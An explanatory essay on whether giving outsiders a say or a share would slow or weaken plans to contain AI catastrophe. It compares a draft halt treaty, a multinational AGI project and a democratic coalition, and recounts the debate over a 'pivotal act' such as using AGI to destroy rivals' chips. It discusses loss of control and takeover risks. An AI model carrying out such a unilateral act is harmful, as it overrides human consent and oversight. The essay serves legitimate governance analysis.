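# Would inclusiveness slow or weaken plans to contain AI catastrophe?

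## Containment plans, inclusiveness and what is in dispute

Many AI researchers and some heads of AI companies think AI systems much more capable than today's could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists four routes to disaster: people lose control of AI systems, malicious or careless people misuse them, great powers go to war over them, or a harmful order such as a global dictatorship becomes permanent. A containment plan is a plan to stop anyone from building or releasing AI that dangerous.

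Plans to contain AI catastrophe tend to rely on speed, secrecy and tight security. Critics argue that a plan that a few people make for everyone else will lack the cooperation it needs. They ask for inclusiveness provisions, terms that give outsiders a say or a share. The dispute is whether these provisions would slow and weaken containment, or containment would fail without them.

### Three kinds of plan

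A halt is an enforced international stop to the development of more capable general AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would ban any training run (the computation that produces an AI model) above 10²⁴ FLOP (elementary arithmetic operations), and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit is below the amount used to train models that the public already uses. Any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (data-centre chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept at a monitored site.

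A race strategy is a plan for one state or coalition to reach advanced AI first and use its lead to make the transition safe. Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposes a coalition of democracies in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. In September he also called for the whole industry to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), so a person can favour both a democratic lead and a slower pace. Barnett and Scher describe a starker race strategy, in which the US government races ahead and takes unilateral control of AI development worldwide.

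A pivotal act is one large action by a single actor, usually using powerful AI, that ends the danger from all other AI projects. The standard example is building self-replicating nanosystems that melt every GPU, the kind of chip on which most AI models run. The wiki entry *Pivotal act* traces this example to a conversation between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI risk. An entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, defines the term more loosely as any event that drastically raises the odds of a good outcome. Only the narrower definition describes a containment plan, because the looser one also covers acts that would leave every rival project running, such as copying fifty human researchers into computers and running them at ten thousand times normal speed.

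### A say or a share

Public consent means that the people who will live under a plan approve it, by a vote or through representatives. Irish voters rejected the European Union's Lisbon Treaty in June 2008 and approved it in a second referendum in October 2009. A government could also hold a referendum on a halt treaty.

Benefit-sharing means giving other countries AI resources, access to AI systems or a share of the profits. Scher and colleagues would offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to states that join the halt.

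Wide participation means giving more states or groups seats in the bodies that make the rules. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a reply to Amodei, Ryan (2026) calls for a United Nations General Assembly process on verifying frontier AI. He would also give the states most exposed to biological and cyber attack a central role in setting test standards.

A plan can grant one of these without the others. For example, a state may sign a treaty and receive chips under it without having a vote on its terms.

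### Four alleged costs

The first objection is that inclusiveness would cause delay. Every party with a right to refuse adds a negotiation that can stall, so Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in amendments. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. If that holds, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ × 3⁻ᵗ after *t* years, which is about 5.8 × 10²³ after six months and 10²² after a little over four years. Their draft requires no approval or monitoring below 10²² FLOP. A treaty that starts late must therefore either set lower thresholds, which means inspecting more computers, or accept more capable AI. Chips also spread during the delay, and governments may build secret facilities.

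How much a few months matter depends on the pace of AI progress. The best-known gauge is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, though METR's confidence interval for the last runs from 5 to 66 hours. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) puts the doubling time in METR's original plot at four months. At that rate, the horizon grows almost threefold during a six-month delay and eightfold during a year's delay. The pace may also be rising. After examining Anthropic for eleven weeks, METR estimated that the company now improves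 its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. AI performance on real work lags behind the benchmarks. OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, estimates that its agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, which is double the 23% of March but still far from a twelve-hour horizon. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such company data that the well-known trend lines badly overstate what AI can do in practice. If he is right, a delay of months matters less than the doubling time suggests.

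Dilution is the weakening of an agreement's terms to win more members. When a deal needs everyone's signature, the government that wants the weakest terms can hold out until it gets them. This reduces the agreement's depth, which is how far it makes members depart from what they would have done anyway. In the draft halt, the training thresholds are an obvious target for this bargaining because Scher and colleagues leave them open to negotiation. If the ceiling were set above the largest training run anyone plans, every government might sign, but the ceiling would not affect any planned run.

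Letting outsiders check a laboratory's work risks exposing its secrets, because inspectors must see some of that work and each person who sees it could leak it. Scher and colleagues list the loss of sensitive information among the risks of their own agreement. This autumn, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also called the redacted material commercially sensitive, so the episode is weak evidence of how dangerous the information was. It does show that the same document can help both outside reviewers and rival developers.

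The particular worry about benefit-sharing is diffusion, the spread of dangerous capability, hardware or knowledge to more actors. A country that receives chips for permitted uses may later expel the inspectors and keep the chips. Scher and colleagues concede a similar risk in their own agreement, which leaves existing chips in place and so could let a country that breaks the rules build superintelligence quickly. They estimate that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if the coalition instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them. Leaked secrets can also cause diffusion, but sharing chips carries the risk even if no secrets leak.

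### Four claimed returns

Advocates of inclusiveness start with coverage, the share of actors able to build dangerous AI who are bound by an agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. A pact between the United States and China without global enforcement would fail when the next closest actor caught up, probably within a couple of years. Offering such actors a share of the benefits or a say in decisions gives them a reason to join. However, a hundred signatures from countries without advanced chips or AI researchers would add little to coverage directly, because it includes only capable actors.

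A separate argument is that inclusiveness improves compliance after countries sign, because people are more willing to follow rules and report breaches when they helped write the rules or benefit from them. The draft halt depends on this willingness because counting chips cannot reveal forbidden research on algorithms. Scher and colleagues would look for that research through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers, among the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to do it. Ryan predicts that a system designed by advanced economies and presented to everyone else will not win cooperation. He argues this from principle and offers no case in which exclusion led states to break a rule.

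An agreement must also last. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could run for decades, through many changes of government. Members who receive a continuing benefit would lose it by leaving, and a public that approved a treaty may punish a leader who abandons it. Amodei relies on the continuing benefit when he proposes to keep increasing both the attractions of joining his coalition and the disadvantages of staying outside it.

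Finally, outsiders may catch mistakes. Nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous AI, as Scher and colleagues admit, so some rules in any plan will be wrong. Drawing on Anthropic's voluntary safety rules, Amodei says that when a list of requirements is fixed, ones that matter very little can easily take up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks are left out. A health ministry with few hospital beds may see a gap that a chip expert in Washington overlooks. It can close the gap only if it has some power to change the rules, and that power also causes delay. Scher and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the uncertainty, because they expect an agreement to adapt faster when fewer parties must approve each change.

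### Legitimacy and enforcement

Several of these benefits depend on legitimacy. A rule is legitimate in the descriptive sense when the people it governs believe it deserves obedience, and in the normative sense when it does deserve obedience, whatever anyone believes. Enforceability is the practical ability to detect violations of a rule and to stop or deter them.

Only descriptive legitimacy can be a causal precondition of enforcement. Enforcement consists of things people do, such as a customs officer opening a crate of chips, an engineer reporting her employer, or a parliament voting for sanctions. What they do depends on what they believe, want and fear. Customs officers who think a treaty is a swindle may wave the crate through even if the treaty is fair, and they may enforce an unfair treaty that they think is fair. Fairness can still affect enforcement indirectly, because people who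 watch a fair procedure may come to trust its result.

A government may owe people a say even if it doesn't improve enforcement. That is a moral claim, so evidence about compliance can't settle it. Ryan holds in his essay that rules are legitimate only if those who must comply had some part in shaping them, which reads as a standard of fairness. He also predicts that excluded states will withhold cooperation, which evidence could support or refute.

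The causal claim has three versions, which differ in strength. Let *L* be the share of the governed who believe that a rule deserves obedience, and let *E* be the least effort in inspection, inducement and force needed to make the rule hold.

- Legitimacy is necessary: below some level of *L*, no amount of *E* is enough. One clear case of lasting enforcement against people who reject a rule would refute this as a general law.
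- Legitimacy lowers the cost of enforcement: some finite *E* always suffices, but it rises substantially as *L* falls. Anyone who holds this view has to set the saving against the costs of delay, dilution, disclosure and diffusion.
- Legitimacy merely helps: *E* falls a little as *L* rises, and other factors can easily swamp the difference.

Ryan's wording fits the strongest claim, since he says that any serious framework for managing risk requires both verification and legitimacy. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, expect the United States and China to draw in most of the world by influence and inducements, with sanctions where those fail, and to suppress dangerous projects elsewhere. Yet they also say that no halt will happen until world leaders understand the danger. The claim therefore has to specify whose belief it is about, because on their account belief is essential in Washington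 and Beijing but much less so in reluctant states.

Legitimacy is also only one way in which inclusiveness might work. A government may keep a treaty it thinks unjust because benefit-sharing gives it chips.

### How the plan changes the effect

The same provision can help one plan and hurt another, because the plans fail in different ways. A halt can fail if even one capable actor stays outside it. A race strategy fails when the leader loses the lead, and a pivotal act fails when someone learns of it in time to interfere. The table lists the main effects each provision could have.

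| Provision | Halt | Race strategy | Pivotal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public vote before the plan begins | Chips and algorithms advance during the campaign; a yes vote may help the halt outlast a change of government | Rivals can catch up while the leader waits; a yes vote may secure long-term funding | The vote warns everyone with a reason to stop the act |
| Access to AI chips for other countries | Draws in members; each site needs monitoring in case its host breaks away | Binds allies to the leader; shrinks the lead if chips reach rivals | Puts more chips within the act's target; a promise of later benefits may soften resistance |
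| Seats for more states in decisions | Widens coverage; may slow changes to the thresholds | Can bring in states that control parts of the chip supply; more people hold the secrets | Replaces the single actor, so the plan becomes a joint one |

The last cell follows from the definition of a pivotal act and reflects a choice that AI researcher Andrew Critch discusses in *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He proposes that many people and institutions could move humanity onto a safer path through many separate acts, which would require more coordination but might be more feasible and involve less extreme risks.

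## What published plans say about who decides and who benefits

A pivotal act needs no rules about votes or seats, because one actor decides. Halts and race strategies usually involve several governments, and some published plans for them specify who would hold power and what everyone else would get. These plans are evidence of what their authors assume about governments, but not of what would work.

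### A council of two

The draft halt treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would create two governing bodies. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China. It sets policy and the budget, and it appoints the director-general of the Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips and monitors training runs. The council acts only when all its members agree, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions.

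The technical body is meant to act quickly. If waiting would be dangerous, the director-general can immediately change the training limits or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Ordinary members have some influence because each sends a representative to the division that decides which research to ban and which only to monitor, but either the United States or China can veto any change the division makes.

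Ordinary members can only suggest amendments to the treaty, which the council has no duty to adopt. The council must send its own amendments to every member with an explanation, but it can then adopt them without a vote outside the council. It must also invite all members to a review conference every three years, though the draft gives the conference no power over the text. The commentary claims that major revisions need substantial support from the parties, but under the drafted article, two governments could rewrite the treaty for everyone else.

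In addition to their point about speed, Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the treaty's limits from short-term pressure to relax them. That protection lasts only while the United States or China objects. The two countries have the largest AI industries, so they have the most to gain from looser limits. A small council prevents reluctant countries outside it from weakening the terms, but if the United States and China both wanted to raise the training ceiling, a hundred worried members would have no way to stop them within the treaty.

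The authors justify the council's make-up by power, not fairness. Other states with significant power or leverage over AI may get seats later, with the choice left to bargaining. None of the draft's fifteen articles provides for a public vote.

A member that suspects another of hiding a data centre can ask the council for a challenge inspection, a search of the site at short notice. Under the consensus rule, with only two council members, China could block a search in China and the United States could block one at home. Each would therefore have to rely on its own satellites and spies, and the draft allows for this. The technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments unfiltered. Any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project may, as a last resort, sabotage it or bomb the hardware, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards.

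Smaller members have less protection and less information. If a training run on their soil needs approval, an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve it in writing. The technical body may share its detailed findings with them if the director-general thinks this could reduce the chance of human extinction, but it doesn't have to. Inspectors would get less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres. Scher and colleagues think unequal inspection makes the treaty easier to accept. They warn that it could hurt the treaty if countries see it as unfair, but they don't raise this concern about the council's seats.

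### Why a pact between two countries would not last

Scher and colleagues expect a pact between the United States and China to last only a couple of years unless someone enforces it worldwide. They base this on an estimate of how far other developers trail the leaders, citing Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models.

Suppose a pact stops the two leading developers today, when superintelligence is a further *s* years of work away. A third developer, *g* years behind, continues at the same pace. It needs *g* years to reach today's frontier and another *s* years to reach superintelligence. Without the pact, the leaders would have needed only *s* years, so the pact delays superintelligence by *g*, which the authors put at a couple of years. They admit that nobody knows *s*. The pact might also collapse before the third developer finishes, because American and Chinese leaders would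 see a rival about to pass them and would have a reason to start again.

After the leaders stop, their lead over a trailing developer could shrink or grow. It would shrink if the trailing developer copied models that American and Chinese companies have released openly. Cutting off that developer's chips would widen it, but the United States and China can't do that alone. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. The draft agreement gives neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands a seat on the first council. Because Taiwan's status is so delicate for China, the draft would have Taiwan declare itself bound and open to inspection instead of signing, as it already does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

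The argument shows that a halt must apply widely, but not that third countries need a vote. The draft's article on sabotage and military strikes applies to states that never joined, so a government that refuses to sign could still lose its data centres. Scher and colleagues want as many members as possible over time. In a scenario they present as hypothetical, not as a recommendation, the United States and China first exchange information about their AI systems and notify each other of large training runs. Other countries then take part using the same forms, and the full treaty comes later. In that scenario, most governments would join on terms that those two had already tested and agreed.

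MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that fear of superintelligence will lead states to join a halt. It compares the halt to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. In its view, states that see superintelligence as a threat of that size would put their quarrels aside and accept large costs. At its peak, US spending on the Second World War exceeded 40% of annual GDP, and MIRI expects a halt to cost far less.

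MIRI lists seven coalitions of enemies, from the Greek cities that fought Persia to the campaign against Islamic State. These examples support the claim that enemies can cooperate quickly, but they are weak evidence about how long enemies will keep cooperating. By the dates in the essay, none of the coalitions lasted more than ten years, while the halt might have to last for decades. MIRI accepts that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. A successful halt could also make the threat harder to see, because nobody would be watching new AI systems grow more capable, and if their fear faded, members would need another reason to stay.

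MIRI contrasts the halt it proposes with the nonproliferation section of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. As MIRI describes it, that section is about keeping the ingredients and products of AI development away from rogue actors, such as terrorists, whom threats cannot deter. Such a policy does not need the consent of the actors it targets. A halt is stricter because it also forbids those products to superpowers and large companies, so it needs the agreement of the powerful governments that could otherwise build them.

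### What members of the halt get, and what leaving costs

The draft treaty does not promise members payment or a share of profits. Its preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, in language that Scher and colleagues modelled on the NPT. In practice, members benefit by being allowed to own large sets of AI chips under inspection and to buy more from each other. Sales between members are approved by default, while sales to non-members are refused by default.

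Chipmaking equipment is harder to get, even for members. Each transfer needs the council's consensus, after an assessment of the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues explain that AI chips typically last only a few years, whereas a factory can keep producing them for many more. They worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. The council may also cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year.

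Much of this benefit is keeping access that countries already have. Today a country can buy chips without joining any treaty, subject to export controls. Under the draft it would have to join to keep doing so, which is a much stronger incentive for a country with large data centres than for one with none. The paper suggests that the coalition could also stop outsiders from renting chips in member countries or using AI models over the internet. That would affect poorer countries, but it would give them a reason to avoid exclusion rather than a share of the gains. The paper's sketch of the early stages mentions pooling resources so that countries could benefit from AI without running programmes of their own, but the treaty articles do not include this.

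Any member may withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it must disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or transfer them to sites the council approves. After leaving, it remains open to attack if it starts a forbidden project. This withdrawal clause goes further than any that Scher and colleagues readily found in past treaties. In writing it, they had in mind North Korea, which left the NPT and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

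The clause works only if the departing state cooperates or the others are willing to use force. The paper mentions a stronger method, in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips. The draft omits this method because its authors preferred minimal measures.

### A joint project with a majority shareholder

Some authors propose that countries build advanced AI together instead of banning it. An early example is MAGIC, a multinational consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023. Scher and colleagues reject joint projects because nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system pursue human goals, no matter who builds it.

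In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after an intergovernmental satellite organisation. The plan is a race strategy in which a coalition would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, then use its lead to slow down at dangerous moments. He accepts that the plan would bring AGI sooner. Members would need the project's approval for any run above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. MacAskill presents the plan tentatively and expects many details to be wrong.

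Five of the project's nine founding members, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, so they have arrangements for handling secrets. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply hard-to-replace parts of the chip industry, which gives them bargaining power. MacAskill also expects a small group to reach agreement faster. Other governments and very large companies may join later by buying shares. He presumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder, and he leaves Taiwan out to make China more likely to join. Both treaty drafts therefore keep Taiwan, the world's main producer of AI chips, out of the inner circle for the sake of relations with Beijing.

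MacAskill admits that this membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to avoid a single nation making all the decisions. He thinks a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but less feasible and vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. He lists political feasibility first among the things such a project needs.

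Voting power is proportional to shares. The United States holds 52%, and the other eight founders hold 15% between them. Countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained large models without permission or attacked a member, together receive 10%. Later members can buy the remaining 23%, but companies that do so get no vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has on its own. Major decisions, including when to release a model, what limits to place on its goals and which countries are in good standing, need two-thirds of the votes. In the main proposal, they also need the approval of at least six of the nine founding members.

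The founders' separate approval matters a lot because some shares carry no vote. Suppose the 10% for countries in good standing is non-voting, and let *c* be the percentage of shares that later member countries buy. The American share of the votes is then 52 / (67 + *c*). If those countries buy the whole 23%, the United States has about 58% of the votes. If companies buy it all, the United States has about 78%. It could carry the shareholder vote on a major decision alone unless other countries bought more than 11% of the shares. MacAskill's summary gives the American share of votes as 52%, in which case the United States would need almost 15 percentage points from others. It could block any decision under either reading.

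The treaty text that MacAskill attaches leaves out the founders' separate approval. Changes to the treaty also count as major decisions, so one country might be able to rewrite it. The text also omits two physical safeguards that are in the main proposal, which MacAskill includes in case the United States tries to take over the project after AGI exists. The first would give every founder access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The second would give each founder part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders. Without these safeguards, the smaller founders could not physically enforce their say and would depend on the American government keeping its word when it had the most to gain from breaking it.

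The project shares more with outsiders than the halt does. Countries in good standing receive part of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the models, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Half of their 10% is divided equally among countries and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, a country with 2% of their combined population would hold about 0.13% of the project. MacAskill hopes these benefits will discourage outsiders from stealing model weights or racing the project, and he thinks sharing them is fairer. Countries that lose their good standing are shut out of all AI-related trade. This is one of the major decisions, so the security of outsiders' share depends on the voting rules.

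MacAskill suggests ways to persuade the United States to give up even this much control. The other democracies could first form a bloc, then offer money, talent and secure supplies of chips, or threaten to withhold chipmaking machines. He concedes that many of the threats look unlikely today but expects them to become more plausible if governments believe AGI is close. His treaty would also be temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. That gives outsiders a chance to renegotiate the terms, but by then the founders may be much stronger.

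### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's June 2026 essay also starts from speed, arguing that Congress can take several years to pass a law, while AI may take only a year or two to become what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He would therefore require independent tests of large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. He would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. Companies would have to guard their model weights against theft.

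Under this plan the US government makes the main decisions, and Americans consent to the plan through Congress. People who lose their jobs to AI might receive wage insurance or, if the losses prove large and permanent, a basic income. Taxes on AI companies or on capital gains could pay for this support. Other democracies in the coalition benefit by getting access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

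Such access can be insecure. The day after Amodei published the essay, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). An order covering all foreign users would also cut off members of a democratic coalition. An ally gains little from a promise of access unless the promise binds the government that can cut that access off.

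Ryan objects that a closed coalition provides neither verification nor legitimacy. Verification requires access to laboratories and data centres outside the coalition, and governments there can refuse it. The coalition can, however, offer outsiders a part in writing the rules, which legitimacy in his sense requires.

Amodei, the coalition's best-known advocate, has since partly changed his position. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the steps he proposes. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the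 law would prevent this. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wants companies to begin voluntarily because laws take time, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

This answers part of the objection about verification. An evaluator inside a company can check whether staff follow the company's stated safety practices, including during training. Evaluators cannot do this in a country that keeps them out, which is why the third step matters. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Amodei now thinks control over the pace of AI cannot be limited to Western democracies. He therefore accepts Ryan's point about coverage, but how anyone would verify an agreement with China remains an open question.

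The September plan changes much less on legitimacy. Companies in democracies would write the standards in the second step, before their governments approached anyone else in the third. The Indian Express reports that Amodei still wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. China would have to slow down while behind, under standards it had not helped to write. The plan also falls well short of the United Nations process that Ryan asks for.

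The early reaction from China fits his prediction. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". This is only weak evidence that a seat would have won China's cooperation. The newspaper also attacked the plan's technological barriers, and Beijing would have reason to resent chip controls even if it had helped write the safety standards.

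Americans have raised the question of consent too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's pace could protect the leader's position, so even a sincere proposal from the leader needs someone else's approval. In November, Amodei (2026) followed up with principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The blogger thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei offers five elements as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state laws. Legislation would answer Karpf's complaint by letting elected representatives decide, though people in other countries would still have no vote.

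### The plans compared

The table uses the main version of MacAskill's proposal, with the founders' separate approval and the physical safeguards.

| | Scher and colleagues: draft halt | Forethought: Intelsat for AGI | Amodei: June essay | Amodei: September essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | The United States on most matters; two-thirds of votes and of founders on major ones | The US government, after independent tests | Companies in democracies first, then governments |
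| Who consents | States that join; the coalition may use force against the rest | Nine founders; later members accept their terms | Congress, and allies that join the coalition | Companies at first; authoritarian governments in the last step |
| Who benefits | Members may keep and buy chips under inspection | Investors share profits; compliant outsiders get 10% of the shares and access to models | Allies share chips; displaced workers at home may get support | Everyone, if the extra time makes AI safer |
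| What stays secret | Commercial and military information that inspectors see, except what the treaty requires them to report | Model weights, in parts that the founders hold | Model weights | Leading models, which companies protect from theft and copying |
| Main reason given | The treaty should match the balance of power and adapt quickly | A small group can agree sooner, and the United States might accept it | AI moves faster than legislation | Safety work needs time to catch up |

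## The argument over acting alone

Unlike the plans above, which all need governments to agree to something, a pivotal act would need nobody's agreement. The case for one rests on the belief that agreement can't remove the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made that case in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Andrew Critch opposed the idea in two posts the same year, and readers argued both sides in the comments.

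### A deadline that restraint only postpones

Yudkowsky argues that dangerous AI abilities would spread quickly because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading one, followed by weaker and weaker actors. If all the powerful developers held back together, he thinks they would only delay the day when someone careless destroys the world. His objection is therefore more about whom an agreement would cover than about its timing.

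The one exception he allows is a complete worldwide stop to progress in both hardware and software. He later called for a shutdown of AI development in a Time article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, and MIRI's draft halt is an attempt to write the rules for such a shutdown.

He thinks modest uses of AI won't help without such a stop. A developer could build a weak, safe system, but a rival could build a dangerous one six months later. Any system powerful enough to stop every other project would be powerful enough to do terrible harm, so its builders couldn't rely on weakness to keep it safe. He concludes that while only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it for a pivotal act. His usual example is destroying all GPUs, but he says he doesn't advocate this and mentions it only to show roughly how much power the task would take.

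His conclusion also depends on how bad he thinks the alternative is. He would accept a less than 50% chance that an AGI carrying out such a task would kill more than a billion people, because he thinks extinction is almost certain otherwise. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% could agree with him about the spread of chips and still reject that gamble.

### What the intention does before the act

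Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) answers a version of the argument that he had heard from dozens of people. He accepts that AGI could cause extinction, and that if one group builds it safely and other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denies that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. He argues that before a company has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who didn't believe they were possible. Those outsiders can then help to regulate AI, so the company doesn't have to do everything itself, by force, at the last minute.

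Critch also thinks the plan would do damage for years before anyone carried it out. A company that intends to shut down its rivals by force has to hire people who will tolerate its hostility toward the rest of the world. They will find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which will stop wanting to work with them. As the company grows, its staff will know each other less well and may suspect that colleagues with different opinions will betray the plan. Some will leave for other companies, and word of the plan will spread. Rivals will then fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they will take more risks to reach AGI first, which can cause the reckless race that the plan's supporters wanted to end. If the company wins anyway, its staff will feel pressure to act before anyone can stop them.

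This is a prediction, and Critch names no company that went through it. It is still plausible, because a rumour of the plan could alarm rivals even if nobody attempted it. For the same reason, he wants people to stop making ambiguous jokes about it. He wants humanity to be able to shut down dangerous hardware in an emergency, but he wants someone other than AGI developers to plan and build that capability.

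### Many institutions instead of one

Critch's second post, *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, addresses *AGI Ruin* directly. He agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak and safe act would be enough, and takes this as a reason for no single actor to try. Suppose the world needs much better computer security, plus emergency equipment that can shut down computers running rogue AI. One institution imposing this on everyone would be a pivotal act. The world could reach the same outcome through what Critch calls a pivotal process, in which several states and companies each build or install a part of it.

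He expects the process to be safer because the changes arrive piece by piece, and more practical because nobody involved would seem about to transform the whole world without asking. He doesn't predict that humanity will solve the coordination problems.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence the plan would involve against countries that refused. Critch's post has no answer to this. Dividing a task among many institutions may reduce the number of governments that hold out, but it leaves open how to deal with any that still refuse. MIRI's draft halt includes measures for dealing with them, among them sabotage and military strikes.

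### The comparison with joint action

John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, objected in a comment on Critch's first post that Critch never compares the problems of acting alone with the difficulty of getting all the major governments to carry out an effective plan together. Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the act without counting the damage done by years of planning it. Wentworth answered that listing problems settles little without that comparison. Even allowing for other people's reactions, he thought aiming to act alone raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude".

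"Multiple orders of magnitude" means a factor of at least a hundred. No probability can exceed 100%, so Wentworth's claim implies that joint action has at most a 1% chance of success. If a lone attempt had a 20% chance, joint action would have at most 0.2%. Wentworth doesn't estimate either chance.

Wentworth's main evidence is the failure to ban gain-of-function research, which The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes as genetic manipulation that can make pathogens more virulent or transmissible. He pointed out in 2022 that the world had not banned the research despite having plenty of frightening demonstrations and ideas for regulating it. He expects AI to be harder to ban because its dangers are harder to notice and companies can make far more money from it. Another commenter challenged Critch to get gain-of-function research banned before returning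 to AI.

One failed ban is weak evidence that the chance is below 1%. The United States did pause funding for some of this research from 2014 to 2017, so a major government was able to stop temporarily. In a later discussion, someone answered Wentworth by citing US restrictions on selling AI chips to China, a costly and disruptive measure with no equivalent in virology. The restrictions are good evidence that a government will act forcefully on AI, but the United States imposed them on a competitor, so they do little to show that rivals will hold back together.

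Eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team gave their own views in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. They disagreed about whether the world could cooperate to avoid building AGI. One thought that worldwide cooperation would be very difficult, but that cooperation among Western AI companies was feasible and might provide enough time. The need for a pivotal act was among the claims the team rejected most strongly. Its members thought somebody had to end the period of acute danger, but not through one sudden act by a small group. A pivotal act by someone else would target their employer, so they had their own reasons to dislike the idea.

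### The unilateralist's curse

One commenter under Critch's first post thought a careful team could weigh the risk of acting now against the risk of waiting, and asked whether there was any reason to think teams would get this wrong in a systematic way. There is a reason to worry even if no team is biased. Suppose that ten actors are each able to carry out a drastic act that would in fact do harm. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging the act to be good, and their errors are independent. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

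1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

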